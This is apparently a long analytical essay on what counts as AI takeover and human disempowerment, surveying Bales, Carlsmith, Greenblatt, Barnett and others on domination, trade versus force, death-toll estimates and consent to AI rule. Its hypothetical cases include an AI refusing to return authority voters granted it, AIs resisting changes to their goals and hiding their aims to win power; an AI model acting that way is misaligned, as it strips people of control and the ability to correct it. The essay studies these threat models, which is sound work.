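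Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. This is a small, real example of why approval is poor evidence that people are in control. Developers also use human ratings to teach models how to behave. The researchers tested a model that scores AI responses during training and found that it sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering response, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

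The study falls well short of testing gradual disempowerment. It mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does next. Two of its four authors also helped write the original gradual disempowerment paper, and the other two work for Anthropic. The four suggest one link between the two subjects. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams do better work but express values that their human members don't really hold, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be doing the work.

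The study measured what happens to individuals, but the gap concerns whole societies. A more direct test would follow many governments as they automated their work and check whether changes in public opinion still led to policy changes. It would have to measure opinion before AI systems influenced it, which becomes harder as more people ask those systems for opinions.

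## What counts as the disempowerment of humanity

"Disempowerment" can mean losing a say over policy or losing control over one's own life. People could lose either one and keep the other. In a country where public opinion no longer affected policy, for example, people might still choose their own jobs, friends and homes. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment, and asks whether AI systems that gained a great deal of power would take any of it from people.

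### Power over and power to

"Power over" someone is, roughly, the ability to get that person to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. "Power to" is the ability to do a wide range of things. A woman living alone on a fertile island with a good boat has plenty of power to act but no power over anyone. A prison guard with large debts has power over the inmates but may be able to do little else.

Bales counts power over people as disempowering only when it is illegitimate, and calls such power domination. He borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach does it to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use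 it against the interests of the people subject to it.

His second kind, incapacitation, is a loss of "power to". AI systems incapacitate people by undermining their capacity to build flourishing day-to-day lives, for example by making it hard to get food and shelter or to form relationships. Disenfranchisement, the third kind, is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. Human influence here includes any process in which humans play a central role, even the whims of a single dictator. The four-part definition of takeover requires disenfranchisement but not the other two kinds, though they might accompany a takeover.

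All three concern what people are able to do or influence. Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, define disempowerment by outcomes instead of capacities. If a man who writes good letters sends his wife an AI-written one expressing feelings he doesn't have, he has acted inauthentically. He is disempowered in their sense, although he has lost no ability. They also say that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. Their definition can be applied to a transcript of one conversation, but it can't show whether humanity has lost the ability to run its own affairs.

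### Why an AI's gain need not be a human loss

A simple argument says that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power. Bales shows that this argument uses "power" in two senses. With the senses written out, it runs:

1. Whenever one party dominates another, the other is disempowered.
2. AI systems will gain the power to do many things.
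3. Therefore humans will be disempowered.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true, because domination always has a victim, but people can gain power to act without one. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and the patients who recover can also do more.

The second premise has to be about power to do things, because the usual arguments for AI power-seeking support only that. A theorem-proving system has a reason to acquire more computers, but it doesn't follow that it has a reason to seek control over people.

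Bales considers two candidates for the missing step in the argument. AI systems might seek power over humans as a means to their other goals, or they might acquire or use power in ways that happen to leave humans with less of it.

### Gaining power over people

An AI system might want power over people to use their labour and to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. This power would probably be illegitimate because the system would be serving its own interests, though that depends partly on what legitimacy requires. Suppose an AI pays people well to work on its projects and they end up better off. On one view that Allen discusses, this is still domination because the AI does not exercise its power for their benefit, while on another it isn't, because they do benefit. Bales leans towards calling it domination and weighing that harm against the benefit.

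Domination of this sort might leave people's lives and institutions largely intact. A well-paid employee can have a good life, and an AI could protect itself by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Whether it would go further depends on what Bales calls the scope of its goals. A stock-trading system with a narrow goal might aim to give good advice on one trade within the next minute, while one with a broad goal might aim to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how.

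A system with broadly-scoped goals would have reason to get as much work out of people as it could, to treat even minor interference as a threat, and to keep civilisation's resources serving its goals for as long as possible. Domination could then lead to incapacitation and disenfranchisement. A system that cares only about the next minute has little reason to care how civilisation develops, though Bales allows that many such systems might together have the same effect as one ambitious system. He considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broadly-scoped goals.

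The argument also depends on AI being neither too weak nor too strong, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't gain power over people. A very strong one might do every job better than people and face no threat from them, so it would gain little by controlling them. The zone exists only if AI could force people to obey at a lower level of capability than the level at which their labour would no longer be useful to it and their resistance would no longer be a threat.

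If there is a zone of capability in which AI can control humanity but still needs it, AI that improves gradually will pass through that zone at some point. But the zone might not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be too capable to need it. Domination could also be temporary, ending once the system no longer needed people. That wouldn't make them safe, since the system would then have one less reason to avoid harming them.

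### Force or trade

Even an AI in the Goldilocks zone might do better by trading with people than by forcing them to obey. Countries sometimes fight for one another's resources, but they often find it cheaper and less risky to buy them. An AI that used force would also risk retaliation from people, who could use any AI systems they still controlled or ally with its rivals.

Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries can make it more likely, because each country depends less on any one partner. He suggests that trade might therefore do most to keep the peace in a world with just one advanced AI. But people in that world would have no other advanced AI to turn to for help.

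The AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes a stronger case for trade in an online reply to Dung, whose paper argues that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett says standard economic models show that rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate usually prefer a deal to a war, even if they have nothing in common. He reports that most people he has asked expect genetically engineered humans or brain emulations to trade and compromise rather than try to disempower everyone else. In his view, shared values don't explain this cooperation, since the models predict peace without them.

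Dung is not persuaded by the comparison with humans. He thinks a single, coordinated and sufficiently powerful human agent who cared nothing for others would plausibly try to take control. He finds it hard to predict what would happen if the agent were less coordinated or cared somewhat about other people. In the same discussion, the computer scientist Wei Dai adds that economists still disagree about what causes wars, and gives the example of an AI faction that believes it has a 99 per cent chance of winning, facing humans who believe they have a 50 per cent chance.

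A simple calculation shows why those beliefs would be a problem. Suppose a war would destroy a fraction *c* of all resources and the winner would take the rest. Let *p* be the AIs' estimate of their own chance of winning, and *q* the humans' estimate of theirs. If both sides care only about their expected share, they can agree on a deal only when

(p + q)(1 − c) ≤ 1.

In Wei Dai's example, p + q is 1.49, so a deal is possible only if war would destroy at least about a third of everything. If both sides agreed that the AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning, p + q would be 1, and a deal would be possible if war would destroy anything at all.

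But humans might get a poor deal. If war would destroy 10 per cent of everything, and both sides agree on the odds, people would accept any share above 0.9 per cent and the AIs would offer at most 10.9 per cent. The AIs would therefore get at least 89.1 per cent without a war. Barnett's argument is a good reason to doubt that AIs would conquer people by force, but a much weaker reason to think that people would keep their influence over civilisation. Bales also points out that trade can become a way to control others, as critics say of the World Bank and China's Belt and Road Initiative.

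### Losing out without being ruled

AI systems whose goals have nothing to do with people could also disempower them. A system can gain power to act by acquiring resources, such as land, minerals and factories. Sometimes this leaves nobody worse off. For example, a system that invents a better mining method may increase the amount of metal available to everyone. But a system might instead steal resources because that is easier, or buy up a resource that is in short supply.

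Using resources can hurt people too. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that anyone who plants trees or poisons forests decides "possibilities and burdens for generations to follow". AI systems that changed the physical world on a large scale would also decide what possibilities and burdens people have.

This route doesn't require the system's capability to fall in a Goldilocks zone. A system could be so capable that it didn't need human labour and human resistance posed no threat to it, and still have a use for the land under people's houses. Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else" expresses the most extreme form of this worry. This route depends even more heavily on broadly-scoped goals, because a system with modest goals would need only modest resources, although a large number of such systems might together strip an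 area of its resources.

Bales ends by listing the claims that matter most to the case for radical disempowerment. Some AI systems would have to pursue goals, including broad ones that seeking power would help them achieve, and humans would have to be unable to make those goals compatible with human flourishing. The systems would have to be much better than people at relevant tasks and more numerous, and people would have to hand them substantial power voluntarily. The remaining claims are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than trade, and that AI systems will gain power to act in situations where this deprives others of theirs.

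Bales says that these claims needn't all be true, so multiplying their probabilities together would be a mistake. If the Goldilocks zone didn't exist, for example, the argument from resources would be unaffected. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about how capable and ambitious AI will be. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he thinks people should be sceptical of apocalyptic claims that lack strong evidence.

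### When the three kinds come apart

The table below gives four invented or simplified cases. Like most of Bales's paper, it counts only domination that AI systems exercise, not power they hold but never use.

| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI managers control well-paid workers for the AIs' own ends, while human governments still make the laws | Yes, on Bales's view | No | No |
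| AI companies outbid people for food and housing until governments change the rules | No | Yes, for a time | No |
| AI systems force the people of one island to work in mines, while humans govern everywhere else | Yes, on the island | Yes, on the island | No |
| Humans keep Earth, while AI systems hold the rest of the galaxy | No | No | Yes, largely |

In the last case, from Bales, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing civilisation there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own. People have good lives and take no orders, but they have no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy. This could happen if the AI systems cared a little about human autonomy, or if they cared only about themselves but humans had weapons destructive enough to make an attack on Earth not worth the risk.

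People in this future would control about as much as they do today, but only a tiny part of civilisation, since the Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars. Whether they have lost anything depends on what we compare their position with. Bales defines disenfranchisement as losing the influence that humanity would otherwise have had, which might have included settling other stars. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) instead defines human disempowerment as a loss of the "autonomy and dominance" that people now enjoy with respect to nature and other beings. People who kept Earth would keep their current autonomy but lose their dominance, because they would no longer be the most powerful beings, and they could lose it even if the AIs never interfered with them.

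Bales doesn't decide whether the galaxy case counts as disempowerment. He thinks this depends partly on how bad the outcome would be, which in turn depends on whether the AIs' civilisation would be morally desirable and whether people are morally required to put as many resources as possible to good use. He also separates whether to create such systems from how to treat them once they exist. If the AIs had moral status and far outnumbered humans, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence, but that wouldn't be a reason to create them.

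### A rich humanity with almost no say

Barnett raises a similar problem on Earth in his reply to Dung, objecting that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but live very well and are generally treated well. In the other, AI systems keep them poor and oppressed forever. Barnett considers the first acceptable and more or less what he expects by default. He thinks Dung shows that some future in this range could happen and then implies that it would be bad, even though only some of those futures are bad. Dung concedes that he could have defined the term more clearly, and says he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction.

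Humans could become much richer while losing much of their influence. If the world's output grew to 1,000 times today's level and humans received 1 per cent of it, their total income would be ten times what it is today. If the population hadn't changed, the average person would be ten times richer. Humans would become poorer than they are now only if their share fell below 0.1 per cent.

The change might feel like a long boom. If output grew by 30 per cent a year, it would reach 1,000 times today's level in about 26 years. Human income would be ten times higher by then if it grew by only about 9 per cent a year. Everyone could get a large pay rise every year, although the human share of output would fall below half after about four years.

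In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term relative disempowerment for a situation in which people keep their wealth but lose their influence over what the economy produces. Economic growth may hide the loss. Consumer spending now makes up about 70 per cent of US output, so American businesses mostly have to make what people want. In the paper's illustration, human spending could be at most 1 per cent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that nearly all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations with no connection to human needs. They consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's.

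They contrast it with absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. The two could be closer than income figures suggest. A tenfold rise in income doesn't buy ten times as much of everything, because the amount of land on Earth stays fixed even if output grows a thousandfold. If humans and AI systems spent the same fraction of their income on land, humans with 1 per cent of all income could afford about 1 per cent of the land. That is about 186 square metres for each of 8 billion people, less than a tennis court, for homes, farms and everything else. People could spend more of their income on land or find ways to grow food with less of it, or a law could reserve land for them. But Barnett's prosperous future needs one of these things to happen, as well as high incomes.

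A 1 per cent share also doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of influence. If two rival groups of AI systems each held 49.5 per cent of the votes in an assembly, humans with the remaining 1 per cent would decide every question on which the groups disagreed, but if one group held 99 per cent, the humans' votes would never matter. Income is easier to measure than influence, but anyone who uses it to define disempowerment also needs to say how divided the AI systems are and what human money can still buy.

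A different approach is to measure what people can achieve by their own lights. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers an index of this kind for one person who takes advice from an AI. In simplified form,

disempowerment = value the person could attain alone − expected value after taking the advice.

The index measures both values by the goals the person had at the start, so the adviser can't improve its score by changing what she wants. If she could have reached 60 alone and can expect only 45 after following the advice, she is disempowered by 15. If she can expect 80, the index is −20, and the adviser has helped her.

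The paper does not apply this index to humanity as a whole. If somebody did, people in Barnett's prosperous future might well come out ahead, because they would be richer than they could have become without AI. They would come out behind only if they now cared a great deal about having a say. The index therefore captures Barnett's intuition that this future isn't so bad, but it would be a poor test for disenfranchisement, because people could be disenfranchised and still get most of what they wanted.

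Barnett has also argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of relative power could be good from an impartial point of view. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and that people generally don't think this was bad. The comparison is a good argument against the idea that any group's relative decline must be a disaster, but it is less reassuring than it might seem, because aristocrats lost their privileges to other humans and could still vote, work and marry into the families that replaced them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* allows for a similar doubt about its own last premise, saying that disempowerment would be much less bad if misaligned systems tended to create good futures, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the same objectives.

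### How many people have to lose power

The same report describes the disempowerment of "~all" humans, meaning approximately all. If 99 per cent of a population of 8 billion lost power, 80 million people would still have some, more than enough to govern a large country. If 99.9999 per cent lost it, 8,000 would still have some, and they could decide the future if they owned the machines.

A threshold for humanity's disempowerment must therefore specify both the share of power that humans hold and how many humans hold it. Suppose 1,000 people hold 60 per cent of all power, AI systems hold 40 per cent, and everyone else has none. On Bales's definition, humanity is not fully disenfranchised, because humans still play a central role, but nearly all humans have been disempowered. Suppose instead that AI systems hold 99 per cent and 8 billion people share the other 1 per cent equally. Humanity has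 lost nearly all its influence, but no individual has lost everything, and life might be much fairer than in the first case.

No particular pair of numbers is obviously correct. Humans' share of power matters more for defining an AI takeover, because the question is whether AI systems or humans control the future. The number of people who hold power matters at least as much when judging how bad the result would be for most people.

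Whether humanity has been disempowered also depends on who counts as part of humanity. The report quotes Ord as saying that, if humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, the word "humanity" in his definition of existential catastrophe should include them. Under that definition, a future run by AI systems that were moral agents might not be a catastrophe for "humanity", even if every biological human had lost all influence. Including such agents makes sense for Ord because his definition concerns the potential for a good future. A definition of takeover that included them could no longer distinguish human control from AI control.

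### Why disempowerment is not extinction

Extinction would disenfranchise humanity almost by definition, since people who don't exist can't influence anything. Bales mentions one possible exception, in which AI systems carry out a human plan after humans are gone. Disenfranchisement doesn't imply extinction, but it could make extinction more likely. People who want humanity to survive now make many important decisions, and AI rulers might not share that concern.

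*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that need separate arguments. An argument for extinction has to explain why everyone would die, even though people live in many places and circumstances and some might adapt to conditions that killed most others. Showing that AI could defeat governments or wreck the economy isn't enough. The paper also distinguishes extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce. If AI systems made everyone infertile but otherwise left them alone, humanity would not be extinct until the last person died, perhaps a century later.

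### How many people would die in a takeover

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, the expected death toll would be about half of the people then alive, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. He defines death broadly, to include people whose brains an AI rewires without their consent until they are effectively different people.

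Greenblatt considers three ways in which a takeover could kill people:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| AIs expand industry until Earth can no longer support people | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die; about 30% of people die in expectation |
| AIs actively want to kill people or do something equivalent | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5%, if industrial expansion hasn't caused extinction | About 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

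The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die. The expected share of deaths is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or roughly half.

The largest part of the estimate depends on whether AIs would have even a slight motive to spare people while expanding their industry. Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AIs would give up less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI might spare people because it cares a little about them, or because it expects someone else, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for doing so.

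He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough at about 20 per cent, since AIs might, for example, be too impatient to accept a delay or be racing one another to expand. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and saves people from the expansion. He raises this estimate, mainly because AIs might care about people much more than slightly. Slight concern would do less to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when killing people might help the AIs win.

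Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and says he ran out of time to discuss the reasons for a slight motive in detail. The figures are based on his personal guesses, and combining them with arithmetic doesn't make them more reliable. He thinks moderate disagreement about the figures shouldn't change what people do, because survivors would still be disempowered and the future would probably be much worse.

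The result is very sensitive to the 85 per cent. A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes would go no higher than 10 to 15 per cent. With 12.5 per cent, the same calculation gives a 10 per cent chance that a slight motive saves people, down from about 70. The reader's main reason is that AIs would come to care about people for their own sake only if a lot of alignment work had gone right, and in that case there would probably have been no takeover. This is a good objection to relying on the AI's kindness, but its strength depends on how precisely developers would have to succeed at alignment to produce such concern. An AI could be misaligned enough to seize power and still have picked up some weak concern for people from its training.

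Another difficulty is that a billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount. Greenblatt's reasoning works for an AI that would give up a billionth of whatever it had to keep people alive. An AI that likes having people around but would rather have another galaxy for its own projects could also be said to care slightly about humans, but it would not spare them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, states in *The Problem* that human extinction is "the default outcome" if governments do not step in to halt development. That claim is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25 per cent, because it covers both the chance that a takeover happens without government action and the chance that it kills everyone, whereas Greenblatt assumes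 that a takeover has already succeeded. Someone could accept his figure and still think that a takeover was almost certain without government action.

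## Whether lawful, voluntary or benign AI rule counts as takeover

Greenblatt's estimate that about half of all people would die applies to takeovers in which misaligned AIs seize power. AIs might instead come to rule by earning money, winning elections or accepting authority that people offered them, and people might live well under them. Writers who agreed on all the facts of such a future could still disagree about whether it counted as a takeover.

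### Barnett's test case

Matthew Barnett described such a case to Carlsmith in 2024, complaining that people mean very different things by "alignment", "takeover" and "disempowered". In his scenario, governments grant AIs legal rights, and the AIs join human society as equals before the law, able to hold office and write legislation. They are sentient, extremely competent and able to plan far ahead, and no human controls them. Most have alien goals, though most humans regard them as people. Over time they lawfully gain the vast majority of wealth, political power and social status, while humans survive and thrive. Many humans also upload their minds to computers, expand their thinking and stop calling themselves human.

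Barnett asked whether this was an AI takeover and whether it was a bad one. He also asked whether the AIs were aligned, whether the humans were disempowered, and whether the outcome was good for humanity.

Carlsmith said he needed to know two more things about Barnett's scenario. The first was how much power the uploaded humans held. He doesn't count them as AIs, so if they held 60 per cent of all power, he would say no takeover had happened. The second was whether the AIs' alien goals, once achieved, would produce a future with very little value. Barnett seemed to mean that AIs with no human ancestry held most of the power. In that case, Carlsmith's answer is that AIs have taken over and humans are disempowered, even though the AIs gained power lawfully and people live well.

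Carlsmith considers how the AIs take over and what results only when he asks whether the takeover is bad. He calls a takeover uncooperative if the AIs' methods strongly violate current human cooperative norms, for example by breaking laws or using violence, and a bad-future takeover if the future ends up very low in value. Either one makes it a bad takeover. The examples in this table are invented.

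| How AIs gained power | The future they create | Example | Verdict with both tests | Verdict with the test of means only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperatively | Valuable | AIs grow rich selling medicines, win office and build a civilisation that people would admire | Not bad | Not bad |
| Cooperatively | Very low in value | The same AIs fill the galaxy with machinery that benefits no conscious being | Bad | Not bad |
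| Uncooperatively | Valuable | AIs seize power in a coup, then govern well for humans and AIs alike | Bad | Bad |
| Uncooperatively | Very low in value | AIs kill their opponents and fill the galaxy with the same machinery | Bad | Bad |

Carlsmith was at first happy to use one label for both kinds of bad takeover because he wants to avoid both. After Barnett's questions, he leaned somewhat towards judging takeovers only by their means, so that classifying a case wouldn't require judging the AIs' goals. By that test, Barnett's AIs would have carried out a takeover that wasn't bad. They would also count as aligned in the sense Carlsmith mostly uses, meaning that they don't seek power in problematic ways.

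The choice affects only the second row, and both options have awkward results. If both tests apply, two groups of AIs could obey the law equally well for a century, and one would still count as misaligned because of what it later did with the galaxy. Carlsmith tentatively accepts this, though he sees a case for reserving the word for uncooperative power-seeking. If only the test of means applies, a lawful route to a worthless future counts as "not bad", even though anyone concerned about the long-run future would want to prevent it. It seems better to keep both tests and report their results separately, which Carlsmith mentions as an option.

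The test of means is also hard to apply because AIs in office could change the law. Suppose AI legislators pass an act that gives people and AIs votes in proportion to the tax they pay. If AIs pay 99 per cent of all tax, they now have 99 per cent of the votes, and nobody has broken a law. Carlsmith's test refers to current human norms, so a critic could argue that the act violates today's norm of equal votes and call the takeover uncooperative. But today's norms are hard to apply to a voter that can make a million copies of itself just before an election.

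### Power that AIs pay for

Greenblatt's definition for Redwood Research excludes some of these cases. It requires AIs to seize effectively all power, and it doesn't count power they get by paying or trading with humans, as long as they largely keep their side of the deals. Under this definition, the AIs Barnett describes could own nearly everything without having taken over.

The exclusion suits Greenblatt's purpose, which was to estimate how many people would die. AIs that honoured their contracts would presumably let the other parties live, so including them would have mixed two very different risks. But the exclusion also means that nobody may know for decades whether a takeover has happened. For example, AIs might buy all the world's farmland by promising to feed the sellers and their families for life. The exclusion would cover this as trading for power only if the AIs kept delivering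 the food, and they might stop after 20 years.

Three invented cases show how far apart the two definitions are.

Suppose AIs sell useful inventions and use the money to offer every landowner and shareholder twice the market price. After 30 years they have bought and fully paid for 95 per cent of all land and company shares. Carlsmith's definition counts this as a takeover, though a cooperative one. Greenblatt's doesn't, because it excludes trade and because 95 per cent may fall short of "effectively all". But someone with a few shares in a large company prices them by the income they bring, since her votes hardly affect how the company is run. AIs could therefore buy every company without anyone knowingly selling control of the economy.

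If AI candidates won honest elections in every large country, humans would arguably keep most of the political power as long as voters could still remove the AIs, so neither definition would be met. If the AIs became impossible to remove, Carlsmith's definition would apply. It is less clear whether Greenblatt's would. Its exclusion for payments and trades may not cover votes, unless a campaign promise counts as a deal, but winning an honest election isn't normally a way of *seizing* power. That word would fit much better if the candidates had hidden their real goals from the voters.

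**A handover that people regret.** In a hypothetical case, 70 per cent of citizens vote in 2040 to give an AI system permanent authority over energy, defence and research in return for a guaranteed income. By 2060 most of them want that authority back. The system refuses, arguing that the transfer was permanent and that it has paid every instalment. Under Carlsmith's definition this is a takeover if the system holds most of the power. Under Greenblatt's it may not be, because the system acquired its power in a trade and has kept its side of the deal. The four-part definition doesn't exempt trades, so this is a takeover if the system is pursuing its own goals and people can no longer change the result.

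In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) treat a voluntary handover as an ordinary route to takeover. They study "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, AI has taken over when it makes the most relevant decisions on its own and humans can't interfere. This could happen because the AI pursues its own goals, or because people give up their decision power to improve efficiency, expand the economy or keep up with competitors. Growiec and Prettner argue that a true growth explosion would require an AI takeover, because human managers, officials and generals think far more slowly than machines and would hold back growth if they stayed in charge.

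### What makes consent count

AI rule that people choose seems less objectionable than a coup. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may ultimately be the right thing to do. But he wants it to be "a path we chose, on purpose, with full knowledge" of what people were doing and why.

Full knowledge is a demanding condition, since no voter could foresee everything a system cleverer than any human would do. A more practical standard would forbid the system and its developers to hide anything that would change people's minds, such as test results suggesting that it has other goals. The system in the 2040 case would fail this standard if it knew that voters would later regret the transfer and didn't tell them.

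In his notes, Greenblatt classifies some outcomes differently depending on whether people made an informed choice. He counts scanning someone's brain and running it on a computer as death if the person didn't consent and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection, but not otherwise. He also wouldn't call it extinction if humans made an informed decision to stop existing when they could have continued. But "fine with it on reflection" is a weaker standard than consent, because it would let an AI act first and rely on people's later approval, which it might be able to influence.

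Consent also requires a real alternative. Growiec and Prettner expect that many companies will want to keep some decisions for themselves, but that competition from rivals without such limits may force them to give up even those. A director who automates her own job because the company would otherwise fail has legally agreed to it, and so has a government that hands its army to AI because its neighbours have done so. Even if every such decision is voluntary, humanity may never have had the chance to refuse. A treaty that let all countries keep humans in command would have given it that chance.

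If voters could withdraw the AI's authority every ten years, and could really run the power grid and the army without it, they would have delegated power but not lost it, so the four-part definition would not count the arrangement as a takeover. If they couldn't withdraw that authority, it would be a takeover based on a decision they could make only once. Consent can therefore affect whether people have a complaint about losing control, but it can't show that they still have control. This is a reason to prefer definitions that leave consent out and treat it as a separate question.

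Most of the people affected by a permanent handover to AI would be born after it. If the population stayed at 8 billion and everyone lived for 80 years, about 100 million people would be born each year, or a trillion over 10,000 years. Everyone alive at the time of the vote would make up less than 1 per cent of all the people who lived under the result. The handover would be imposed on future people without their consent, much as Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867 without either government asking the people who lived there.

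Earlier generations have always made decisions that later ones couldn't reverse, such as emigrating or clearing a forest, so a decision can't be wrong merely because later people didn't consent to it. How much the later generation can still decide matters more. A corrigible AI might meet part of this concern. Growiec and Prettner use "corrigible" to mean that an AI's goals adapt to new information and stay sound as it improves itself. They doubt that an AI would be corrigible by default. An AI pursuing its present goals has a reason to resist any change to them, and they expect it to lock those goals in permanently.

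### Is gradual disempowerment a takeover?

Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them throughout society, involves many voluntary decisions and perhaps no seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues contrast it with abrupt takeover, but some definitions of takeover include it.

| Definition | Does gradual disempowerment qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2024 | Yes, if AIs end up with most of the power or resources | The route doesn't matter |
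| Growiec and Prettner | Yes, once people can no longer interfere | They include decision power that people give up under competitive pressure |
| The four-part definition | Only if the AIs steer toward goals of their own | Loss of human influence isn't enough |
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | Not without misaligned power-seeking | The argument concerns AIs that seek power in unintended ways |
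| Bales | No | AI systems must actively seize power |
| Redwood Research | No, in the usual version | Nobody seizes power, and AIs gain much of it through trade |

Carlsmith's phrase "power/resources" leaves unclear whether it counts as takeover if humans legally own every data centre and factory but would go bankrupt by overruling the AIs that run them.

### Why catastrophe is a separate premise

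Carlsmith's 2021 argument has separate premises for disempowerment (the fifth) and existential catastrophe (the sixth), because who has power is a different question from how good the future would be. He loosely describes an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach, so supporting the sixth premise takes evidence about what the AIs would do with their power.

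Carlsmith considers several reasons for optimism about that. One is that intelligent minds might all come to pursue the same goals because those goals are objectively right. He finds this unconvincing, and gives the example of an AI whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead.

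Intelligent agents might also learn to treat others well because a general habit of cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith replies that such incentives depend on the agents' relative power, so it would be unwise to rely on AIs much more powerful than humans having a selfish reason to be nice. He adds that the atrocities committed by intelligent, strategic humans aren't reassuring. He also mentions that the AIs might be conscious, feel pleasure, or be partly aligned, any of which could make the future better than people fear.

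He nevertheless gives the sixth premise a probability of 95 per cent, given the other five, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much. A probability that high barely lowers his overall estimate of catastrophe. But someone who accepted his other probabilities and thought AI rulers had an even chance of creating a good future would cut that estimate roughly in half and leave the estimate of disempowerment unchanged.

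Carlsmith's premise covers only unintentional disempowerment. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule the systems they build, but he wants people to have the maturity to understand their options before they lose control.

### Could AIs be worthy successors?

Some writers think a future run by AIs could be worth choosing, or at least accepting. In *Robin Hanson*, an episode of his interview podcast *The Trajectory*, Daniel Faggella uses "worthy successor" to mean the kind of intelligence that people should want to come after humanity. Such a successor might run the galaxy well by its own standards while people had no say, so its rule could still be a takeover.

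Paul Christiano has asked when an AI that isn't trying to do what humans want would still be a good successor. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* summarizes his main claims. He distinguishes between AIs that deserve moral concern because they can suffer and AIs whose preferences would be good to satisfy. An AI that wanted to turn everything into paperclips might be capable of terrible pain, and people ought not to torture it, but its capacity for pain would be no reason to give it the universe. He also thinks that AIs are in some ways more like powerful corporations than like children, and that such corporations often act with little regard for people in general.

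In Christiano's thought experiment, developers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its inhabitants the real world and let them take over. The developers could first test whether the civilisation was decent, for example by checking whether it would hand control to a decent civilisation it had created rather than risk extinction. The idea draws on the golden rule, since people would be treating the simulated civilisation as they would want to be treated in its position.

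Readers raised two good objections. First, to test the civilisation properly, the developers would need to predict how an alien society would behave with real power, which may be about as hard as aligning an AI. Second, if they would hand over power only to beings whose values they approved of, they would be choosing a successor that was aligned in the sense that matters, even though nobody had designed it to be. Christiano answers the general question tentatively. He calls it neglected and, when he wrote, guessed that it was the most important question in moral philosophy. Most moral questions can wait until people have safe AI to help with them, but this one may have to be answered first.

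Robin Hanson is more relaxed about AIs succeeding us. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that natural selection favours instincts to help one's descendants, even those who differ greatly from oneself. He uses "genes" to mean anything that shapes the behaviour of both a person and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least 10,000 years. People are now giving AIs many of the same cultural traits, including friendship, music, law, democracy and liberty, so in his view AIs are descendants who inherit much of what matters about us.

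But selection explains which traits spread, not whether their spread is good. A trait that helped AIs multiply but made their lives miserable would do well by Hanson's standard. Hanson could answer that people are in no position to insist on their own values, which will change anyway. One reply is that even if human values would drift until our descendants created a world we considered worthless, that would be a reason to influence human descendants more, not to stop worrying about AIs.

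In a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should deliberately give most high-stakes decisions to philosophically reflective AIs, which would sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments. The blogger claims this would be much better than locking in current values or keeping humans in control. If people couldn't overrule these AIs, the plan would be a takeover under the four-part definition, because the AIs would change their values in response to arguments rather than to what people wanted.

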